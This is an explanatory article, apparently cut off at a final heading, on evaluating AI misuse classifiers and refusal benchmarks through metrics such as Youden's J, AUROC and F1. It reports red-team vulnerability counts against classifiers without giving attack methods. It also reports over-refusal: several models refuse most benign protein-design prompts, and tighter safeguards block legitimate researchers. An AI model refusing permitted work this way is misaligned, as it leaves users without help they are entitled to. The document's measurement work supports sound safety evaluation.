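# Evaluating safety classifiers and their place in layered safeguards against AI misuse

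## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores a user's request, an AI system's answer, or the whole exchange for harm. Developers of large language models run classifiers alongside the main model to keep people from using it for serious harm, chiefly to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to attack computer systems. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around that training with jailbreaks, prompts written to get answers the model would otherwise withhold. A classifier adds a check that works whether or not the model refuses.

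Classifiers let some harmful exchanges through and block some legitimate ones, such as a microbiologist's routine question about a pathogen. Evaluating a classifier largely means counting these two kinds of error properly, using terms that AI researchers borrowed from medical testing.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user may be a graduate student or someone who intends harm, and both may word the question the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the "dual-use" help (useful for both good and harmful purposes) that the model's safeguards restrict for ordinary users.

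In that system, a fast topical classifier first checks whether the conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A question about pasta would not be checked further, but the virus question goes on to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the generated answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. The main model may already have refused, leaving little to block. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another classifier that monitors the main model's internal activity while it writes. If this classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or ends the answer.

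Blocking is one of several possible responses to a flag. At OpenAI, accounts that collect enough flags may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict the account, invite its owner to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder response, the "fallback", in which the system switches to a less capable model after a biology-related query. Anthropic reports that an update in August 2026 cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. That figure counts all fallbacks, so it measures the reduction in mistaken ones only if nearly all fallbacks were mistakes before the update.

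The harm from a wrong flag therefore ranges from the nuisance of a one-second pause to a ban that can end a research project. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

### Guard models, exchange classifiers and probes

The most familiar kind of safety classifier is a guard model, a separate language model that takes text as input and judges it. A developer can make one by further training a small model on labelled examples or, more cheaply, by writing instructions for a general-purpose model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for cyberattacks, used the second method. It attached each request to a fixed detection prompt, passed the result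 to a Gemini model, and extracted the verdict from the model's reply.

Guard models differ in how much of the conversation they cover. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. An answer that looks innocent by itself can be plainly harmful when read with the question that produced it, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched to an exchange classifier in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It assesses the prompt first, then each batch of tokens (word fragments) in the answer as it appears, taking the preceding conversation into account each time.

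They compared the two designs by red-teaming, which means recruiting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants looked for jailbreaks that would work across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate roughly halved, from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, while computation rose by about 50%. But with only two discoveries, the second rate is very uncertain. If the discoveries were independent, that count would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.001 and 0.03 per thousand, which includes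 the older system's figure. There are good general reasons to read question and answer together, but this experiment supports doing so only weakly.

A probe works differently. A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, its activations, on the way to producing the next token, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score is

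s = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations at a token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the main model has to compute x anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model: a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a text classifier built on the much smaller 4B version, a ratio of about twenty thousand.

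Probes use little compute but seem to lose little accuracy, at least on familiar material. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the smaller of their two guard models and almost matched the larger one, although it flagged benign scientific requests more often. The probe's design matters far more on unfamiliar material. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on attacks in very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99.13% of these attacks, while their preferred redesign missed 3.03%.

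Each probe is also specific to one model. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each. A guard model takes ordinary text as input, so a developer can in principle use the same one with several systems.

### From a score to a decision

Developers set a threshold τ, and the system flags an item if its score s is greater than τ. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A guard model that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust. Its developer can rewrite the instructions to try to get a better balance between missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones, but cannot adjust that balance smoothly.

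Classifiers that run while an answer is being written produce a new score at every token, and a single score above the threshold cuts the answer off. A long, harmless answer therefore has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd spike can't cause the whole text to be flagged. In use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

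Training such a probe is also awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful only in its last paragraph, its harmless opening is labelled "harmful" too, and naive training would push the probe towards flagging such openings. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in the training penalty to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. Harmless openings then have little effect on training, but the probe is still penalised heavily for a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless exchange, which reflects the effect that alarm would have in use.

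### The table of outcomes

Once a threshold is set, every item falls into one of four categories. The invented counts below describe 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Machine-learning papers often call it recall or the true positive rate (TPR). Specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier lets through, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. Some papers call it selectivity. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here the remaining 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms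 sensitivity and specificity in 1947 for medical tests, where sick patients correspond to the harmful items.

Each of these measures is calculated within a single row of the table. Precision is calculated from the first column and is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1%. Overall accuracy, the share of all items the classifier gets right, is of little use when the base rate is low. In this example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

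Precision depends strongly on the base rate. The same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, might screen a million requests of which only 100, or one in 10,000, are harmful. It would catch 90 of them but also flag 19,998 harmless requests, so its precision would be below 0.5%. Anyone reviewing those flags by hand would read more than 200 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Published figures do not always correspond to a box in the table. Anthropic ran the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on live traffic for a month from December 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is the flag rate, the share of all queries that the system would refuse, harmful ones included. It relates to the other quantities like this:

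flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can be at most slightly above 0.05%, which is a strong result for legitimate users. The flag rate alone does not measure sensitivity, since a classifier that was switched off would have a flag rate of zero.

OpenAI reports a test of the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio sent the system biology requests that it had sorted beforehand into those the system should refuse and those it should answer. The system refused 82.9% of the first group (its sensitivity) and allowed 95.3% of the second (its specificity). For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra caught more of the requests it should refuse, but the share of benign requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Youden's J, which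 is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, combines the two rates into one number. The test counted both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals, so it measures the whole safeguarded system rather than a classifier alone.

These error counts depend on which requests are defined as harmful, and developers draw that line in different places. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for its model Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline cyber uses as a safety margin. It also described false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a benign request inside the margin is not an error, but it is a false positive in the table above. Two companies could therefore publish the same FPR while blocking requests from very different numbers of legitimate users.

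### The whole range of thresholds

The table describes an invented classifier at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's behaviour at every threshold, with the true positive rate on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The threshold in the table gives the point (0.02, 0.90). The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing triggers the classifier, and ends at the top right, where it is so low that everything does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a good classifier's curve bends towards the top left. A guard model that returns only a verdict appears as a single point.

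The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has picked a threshold.

AUROC can also mislead badly, because most of the area lies at false positive rates that no developer would accept. A classifier could score 1% of harmless requests above every harmful one and all other harmless requests below every harmful one. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would catch no harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. For a classifier that runs on millions of ordinary conversations, the useful figure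 is its sensitivity at the low false positive rate where it will operate.

### Why developers stack safeguards

No classifier catches every harmful request while letting every harmless one through, so developers use several safeguards against misuse. The usual picture of this comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied failures in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. For Astra, OpenAI lists the layers as the model's trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of threats. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But adding layers also stops more harmless requests. Two layers that each stop 2%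 of them, again independently, together stop almost 4%.

Reason's picture needs a correction for misuse because a determined misuser, unlike an engine fault, looks for the holes. Misses that are unrelated in ordinary traffic may therefore coincide under attack. But a misuser may also have to get through many times. OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Layers can also examine different things. A classifier works on text, whereas a DNA synthesis company can check the ordered sequence and the customer's identity.

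## What Youden's J measures and what it leaves out

Two classifiers often differ on sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the requests it should refuse than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but also more of the ones it should answer. Ranking such a pair takes some rule for trading one rate against the other. Youden's J is about the simplest rule available:

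J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = TPR − FPR

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a J of 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88. It flags harmful requests 88 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

### Origins in weather forecasting and medicine

The formula for Youden's J is 66 years older than its name. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the counts for 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times, was right 28 times, and missed another 23 tornadoes, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

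The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a better score later that year in a *Science* article, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. His score is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of quiet periods for which the forecaster wrongly predicted one. For Finley this gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets zero.

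Meteorologists still use this score under several names, including the Peirce skill score and the true skill statistic. In 1950, the statistician W. J. Youden proposed the same formula for medical tests in the journal *Cancer*, and his name stuck in medicine and much of machine learning.

### Reading the values

J runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the classifier flags every harmful item and no harmless ones. At 0, it flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, so a flag carries no information about whether an item is harmful. A classifier can score 0 by flagging nothing, everything, or a random 30% of items. Even a classifier with 95% sensitivity has a J of 0 if it also flags 95% of harmless items.

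A negative J means that the classifier flags a larger share of harmless items than of harmful ones. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, a paper on diagnostic tests, calls such a medical test "misleading". Swapping the classifier's two verdicts would make J positive, but a developer would do better to check the test data for swapped labels first.

Values in between can be understood in terms of guesswork. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls J "informedness" and interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than left to chance. On average, the classifier with a J of 0.88 makes the same errors as a machine that classifies 88% of requests correctly and rolls a die for the other 12%, flagging the request when the die shows a six. The machine flags 88% + 2% = 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Real classifiers don't work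 this way, but the comparison gives J a concrete meaning.

### The height of the ROC curve

On an ROC plot, J is the height of a classifier's operating point above the diagonal, where the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.02 and a true positive rate of 0.90 has a J of 0.88. J is zero when the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, J rises to a peak, then returns to zero when the classifier flags everything.

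*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that if a higher score never means a lower chance of harm, the largest value of J across all thresholds is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For a safety classifier, these are the score distributions of harmless and harmful items. At any threshold, the share of harmless items scoring at or below it is 1 − FPR, and the share of harmful items is 1 − TPR. Subtracting the second share from the first gives TPR − FPR, which is J at that threshold.

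A classifier's reported J can be ambiguous because it may be the value at the threshold in use or the maximum over all thresholds. The maximum is always at least as high, and it tends to overstate the classifier's performance if the same data were used both to find the best threshold and to measure J there.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is J on a different scale:

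balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Balanced accuracy rescales J so that random guessing scores 0.5 instead of zero, and a J of 0.88 becomes 0.94. The two measures always rank classifiers identically. Powers notes that balanced accuracy is also the area under the ROC curve of a classifier with only one operating point, if straight lines join that point to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A guard model that returns only a verdict can therefore have an "AUC" of 0.94. Comparing it with the AUROC of a classifier that returns scores would be unfair, since a smooth curve through the same point normally lies above those lines and encloses more area.

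### The case for J

A developer can't improve J by flagging more requests at random. Suppose the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity also flagged a random tenth of the requests it now lets through. Its sensitivity would rise to 91%, but its false positive rate would rise from 2% to 11.8%, so J would fall from 0.88 to 0.792.

J also stays the same when the proportion of harmful items changes. When the base rate in the earlier example fell from 1% to one in 10,000, precision fell from 31% to below 0.5%, while J stayed at 0.88. This is useful because test sets rarely have the same mix as real traffic. A company may test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts because it needs enough harmful ones to measure anything. J still depends on which harmful and harmless prompts are in the set.

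Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, argue for J in a neighbouring task, the choice of LLM judges. A judge in this sense is a language model that grades other models' answers, for instance to count how many break a safety policy. Its users want to know which model breaks the policy more often. If a share x of a model's answers are true violations, the judge will on average report a share

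y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + J·x

The violation rate a judge reports rises, on average, in a straight line with the true rate, and the slope is J. If one model breaks the policy in 5% of its answers and another in 15%, a judge with a J of 0.61 will show an average gap of 6.1 points instead of 10. A judge with a J of zero would show no gap on average.

Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 answers, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the acceptable answers, so its J is 0.61. Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%, so its J is 0.49. Judge A is the better choice by J, although Judge B has higher accuracy and F1. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three invented judges, checking each time which judge best ranked five invented models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5%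 for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

The algebra is right, but detecting a difference between two models depends on chance variation as well as the slope. Each measured rate varies from one sample of answers to the next, and false positives add to that variation. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of answers are violations. One judge catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable answers (J = 0.225), while its rival catches 20% and wrongly flags none (J = 0.20). Collot and colleagues prefer the judge with the higher J. Yet the number of answers needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to y(1 − y)/J², where y is the share of answers the judge flags. This is 1.29 for the judge they prefer and 0.96 for the rival, so the judge with the lower J would need about a quarter fewer answers to detect the same difference.

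The simulation doesn't settle the question for safety classifiers either, because it drew each judge's true and false positive rates evenly between 0 and 1. As a result, about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and very few had a false positive rate below 1%. Collot and colleagues add that their argument assumes a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model it grades. That assumption fails if, say, a judge is lenient towards answers from related models.

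### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and machine-learning papers use it widely as a single score. Powers rewrites it, along with accuracy and precision, in terms of the two error rates and c, the number of harmless items for each harmful one:

accuracy = [TPR + c·(1 − FPR)] / (1 + c)

precision = TPR / (TPR + c·FPR)

F1 = 2·TPR / (TPR + c·FPR + 1)

Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on c, but J does not. As harmful items become rarer and c grows, accuracy approaches specificity, so sensitivity hardly affects it. Precision and F1 fall towards zero at any fixed false positive rate above zero. Two papers that measure F1 for the same classifier on test sets with different mixes of harmful and benign items will therefore report different figures, even if its error rates are identical.

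F1 also depends on which class counts as "positive", because it ignores true negatives. In the earlier table of 10,000 requests, F1 is 0.46 if the harmful requests are the positives and 0.99 if the harmless ones are. J is 0.88 either way. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found that F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first criterion is that, on average, no model should score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is that a measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors.

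Precision's dependence on the mix of harmful and benign traffic can still be useful. A manager hiring people to read flagged conversations needs to know what share of the flags will be genuine. J can't provide that, but precision can if it was measured on real traffic or recalculated for the right base rate.

Like J, AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and benign items. Baranovski shows that AUROC equals one half plus the average of J over every share of items that a decision-maker might act on. That average gives acting on the top 10% of scores the same weight as acting on the top 50% or 90%.

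He illustrates the consequence with a lender who has ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and money for only three loans. One model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.72. The first model's top three applicants include one defaulter, which gives a J of 0.2, while the second model's top three all repay, which gives 0.6. The first model has the higher AUROC because it ranks people well near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no decisions. Safety classifiers are a more extreme case. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of live queries, so nearly all of AUROC's average would cover shares of traffic too large for any company to block.

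Van Calster and colleagues don't accept that this makes AUROC misleading. They argue that it clearly measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and that no particular value shows a model is useful. That seems fair, and it means the mistake is made by readers who take 0.99 as a sign that a classifier is ready for use. Those readers could make the same mistake with J. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section that scored 1% of harmless requests above every harmful one had an AUROC of 0.99, and its maximum J is also 0.99. J reveals the problem only when it is calculated at the intended operating point. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that classifier catches nothing and J is −0.001.

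### A million exchanges

Even at the operating point, J can hide a difference that matters a great deal to users. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. The rates are assumed and don't describe any real product. Sensitivity is 90% in the first two columns, and only the false positive rate changes. The last column is for a classifier that never flags anything.

| | FPR 1% | FPR 0.05% | Never flags |
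|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | about 500 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.999% | 99.949% | 99.990% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0.26 | 0 |
| J | 0.89 | 0.8995 | 0 |

As in the tornado example, accuracy ranks the useless classifier first, while J correctly ranks it last. But J barely separates the two working classifiers. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% means about 9,500 fewer harmless exchanges are flagged. The number of harmless exchanges flagged for each harmful one caught drops from 111 to between five and six, which might turn an impossible workload for a review team into a manageable one. Yet J rises by only 0.0095, about what it would gain if the classifier caught one more of the 100 harmful exchanges.

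J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so once the false positive rate is below 1%, J is within 0.01 of sensitivity. CAWCR makes the same observation about forecasts of rare events, where the score tends towards the hit rate. For a classifier that must run on ordinary traffic with very few false alarms, J is therefore almost the same as sensitivity.

Sampling error makes the improvement in J even harder to see. If a developer measures 90% sensitivity on 100 harmful prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, or 0.03 in J, which is about three times the gain from the lower false positive rate. Another test with different prompts could easily reverse the order of the two classifiers on J. The false positive rates would be easy to tell apart, because among 10,000 harmless prompts, one classifier would flag about 100 and the other about 5.

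J also does not show which kind of error a classifier is more prone to. A classifier with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a J of 0.80, and so does one with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity. In the million exchanges, the first would miss 19 harmful exchanges and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, while the second would miss 1 and flag about 190,000. Very few people would consider these results equally good, so anyone who publishes J should also publish sensitivity and specificity.

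### Equal weight for rates, not for errors

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes Youden as writing that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits shows that this holds only when half of the population has the condition. J weights the two error rates equally, but the false negative rate is a share of the people with the condition, and the false positive rate is a share of the people without it. When one group is smaller, each error in that group changes J more than an error in the larger group does.

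In the million exchanges, each harmful exchange that the classifier misses lowers J by 1/100, and each harmless one that it flags lowers J by 1/999,900. One miss therefore weighs as much as 9,999 false alarms. In general, for a base rate P, the ratio is

(1 − P) / P

If harmful exchanges became ten times rarer, the ratio would rise to about 100,000 to 1, although a miss would do no more damage than before. So the value of J doesn't depend on the base rate, but the relative weight it implicitly gives the two errors does. Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example where J gives misses too little weight instead of too much. In their study of ovarian tumours, 49% were malignant, so J would treat the two errors as almost equally bad, but the treatment threshold that doctors often recommend implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as operating too aggressively on a benign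 one.

A ratio of 9,999 to 1 could be reasonable for some safety classifiers. A company might accept 9,999 one-second pauses to stop one conversation that would help somebody build a biological weapon, but banning 9,999 innocent customers would be much harder to defend. Smits makes a similar distinction in medicine. He thinks J makes sense for screening a population in which a disease is rare, because a positive result leads only to a doctor's visit. He objects to using J by default, without asking whether its ratio matches anyone's preferences.

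### Weighted versions

The obvious repair is to let the user choose the weights. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarkers selection and combination based on the weighted Youden index*, use this version to combine several medical markers into one diagnostic score:

weighted J = 2·[w·sensitivity + (1 − w)·specificity] − 1

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and w = 0.5 gives the ordinary J. Sun and colleagues mention pheochromocytoma as a case that calls for more weight on sensitivity, because a missed diagnosis of this tumour can have severe consequences. However, a classifier that never flags anything scores 1 − 2w, which is zero only when w is 0.5. With w = 0.1, that classifier scores 0.8, which a reader used to the ordinary J could mistake for a good result.

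Baranovski gives a form that avoids this:

TPR − k·FPR

Here k sets how heavily the false positive rate counts, and k = 1 gives ordinary J. Using no classifier scores zero for any k. Suppose a company considers one missed harmful exchange as bad as 100 false alarms. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, k is about 100. The classifier with a 1% false positive rate then scores 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10, so for this company it is worse than no classifier. The one with a 0.05% rate scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Their ordinary J scores differ by less than 0.01.

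The drawback is that k depends on both the base rate and how the company weighs the two errors. A developer who doesn't know how much of its traffic is harmful can calculate ordinary J but can only guess at the right k.

Baranovski's main proposal, the policy Youden index, deals with a different limitation. Ordinary J assumes a single threshold, above which the system always acts and below which it never does. Real responses can be more graded. A company might send every exchange with a very high score to a human reviewer and only a random half of those with middling scores. The policy Youden index is the share of harmful items that such a policy acts on, on average, minus the share of harmless ones. An invented policy shows how it works:

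| Score | Chance of review | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 100% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50% | 12% | 0.9% |
| Below 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 99% |

Reviewers would see 80% + 6% = 86% of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% + 0.45% = 0.55% of the harmless ones, so the index is 0.8545. Baranovski proves that the index is always a weighted average of ordinary J at the policy's cutoffs. Here J is 0.799 at the 0.9 cutoff and 0.91 at the 0.5 cutoff. Each cutoff raises the chance of review by 50 percentage points, so the two values get equal weight and their average is also 0.8545.

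The index is useful for comparing two classifiers under a policy that the company has already fixed, because AUROC would also count cutoffs that the policy never uses. But it still gives the harmful and harmless shares equal weight, so when harm is rare, it is almost as insensitive to false alarms as ordinary J. Baranovski suggests multiplying the harmless share by k when the costs are known. With k = 100, the invented policy's score falls from 0.8545 to 0.31.

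## How the choice of test prompts changes the score

J depends on the kind of prompts in a test, though not on the proportion that are harmful. Testers choose the prompts and decide which ones a system should refuse and what counts as a refusal. Any of these choices can shift J by several tenths, which is often more than the difference between two competing systems.

### Three versions of each request

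Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared how 19 language models responded to requests for help with protein design in May 2026. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task with different target proteins. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the dual-use version.

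Fixed rules assign each target a risk tier. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline targets come from organisms that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3 or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets are toxins, or come from organisms that the US government regulates as "select agents" or that require the highest biosafety level.

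Matching the prompts in this way controls for the task. If the benign prompts were mostly about simple tasks and the dual-use prompts about advanced design, a model might refuse more dual-use prompts because of the task rather than the target.

The researchers gave each model every prompt five times. Three other language models graded each answer on a five-level scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, and no usable reply. The researchers used the majority grade, or the most restrictive grade if all three judges disagreed. No judge graded a model from its own company, so a separate panel of two graded an NVIDIA model added later.

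Weidener and colleagues calculated J using the share of benign prompts that a model refused as its false positive rate and the share of dual-use prompts it refused as its true positive rate. They left out the borderline prompts. They also gave every model a separate set of 15 "should-refuse" prompts, again five times each. These prompts ask for practical help with an openly harmful goal and have no protective or medical purpose. A simple program classified the answers to these prompts by searching for typical refusal phrases.

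### Why refusal rate and J disagree

The results for five of the models show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Benign refused (FPR) | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused (TPR) | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
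| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

The overall refusal rate is the average of the three tiers, so refusing a harmless request raises it just as much as refusing a dangerous one. J subtracts the benign refusals instead. Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model, but it refused benign and dual-use prompts at nearly the same rate, so its refusals barely distinguish the two. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J because it answered nearly all the benign prompts.

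Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so tighter safeguards could not raise its sensitivity on this test. Opus 4.7 refused everything Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 21 benign prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points, while J fell by 65%. Anyone who looked only at the refusal rate might have mistaken this for an improvement in safety.

### Which prompts count as harmful

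These rankings depend on treating the dual-use prompts as the harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with the 15 should-refuse prompts as the harmful class. Counting both the borderline and dual-use prompts as harmful gives the middle column below. The benign prompts are the same throughout.

| Model | J, dual-use prompts | J, dual-use and borderline prompts | J, should-refuse prompts |
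|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.649 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.132 | 0.060 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks eighth among the 19 models on the dual-use requests and second on the openly harmful ones. It refused 96% of the openly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use requests. Grok's clear lead over Opus 4.6 nearly disappears if borderline requests count as harmful.

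Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because they consider it harder and more relevant to biosecurity. But their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research framing, so refusing them isn't clearly correct. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could lead to a treatment or a diagnostic test. If a system should answer such requests, then Claude, which refused every one of these prompts, produced mostly false positives, and Gemini may be the best-calibrated model in the first table. The researchers accept that only independent experts could determine which refusals were warranted.

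Another problem with the dual-use version is that a high J shows only that a system reacts to regulated organisms and toxins, not that it can distinguish a misuser from a vaccine researcher. Since the tier depends on the target's classification, a program that looked up each target in the relevant lists could score a perfect 1.0 without considering what the user wanted to do.

Few people would dispute the labels of the should-refuse prompts, but those prompts are easy to recognize because they openly state a harmful purpose. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) instead uses 46 "red-team" tasks whose risks aren't apparent from the plain text, alongside 61 routine research tasks. The AI systems tested refused 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks and 7% to 74% of the routine ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so their J was negative. Systems that do well on openly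 harmful requests can therefore do worse than guessing when the danger is hidden.

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, describes a benchmark that takes account of who is asking. Fifteen experts with doctoral-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts. Systems should refuse 249 of them for everyone because the information could contribute to a catastrophe, refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for anyone. Refusing one of the 149 is therefore correct for an anonymous user but a false positive for a verified virologist, so the same system has a different J for each group.

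*BioTIER* (2026), the accompanying paper, uses the rules for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused and answered 76.3% of those it should have answered, which gives a J of 0.727, compared with 0.677 in RefusalBench. The figures OpenAI published from the nonprofit's test of OpenAI's systems give a J of 0.782 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.652 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so by this measure Astra's extra refusals of dangerous requests outweighed its extra refusals of benign ones.

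### Which prompts count as harmless

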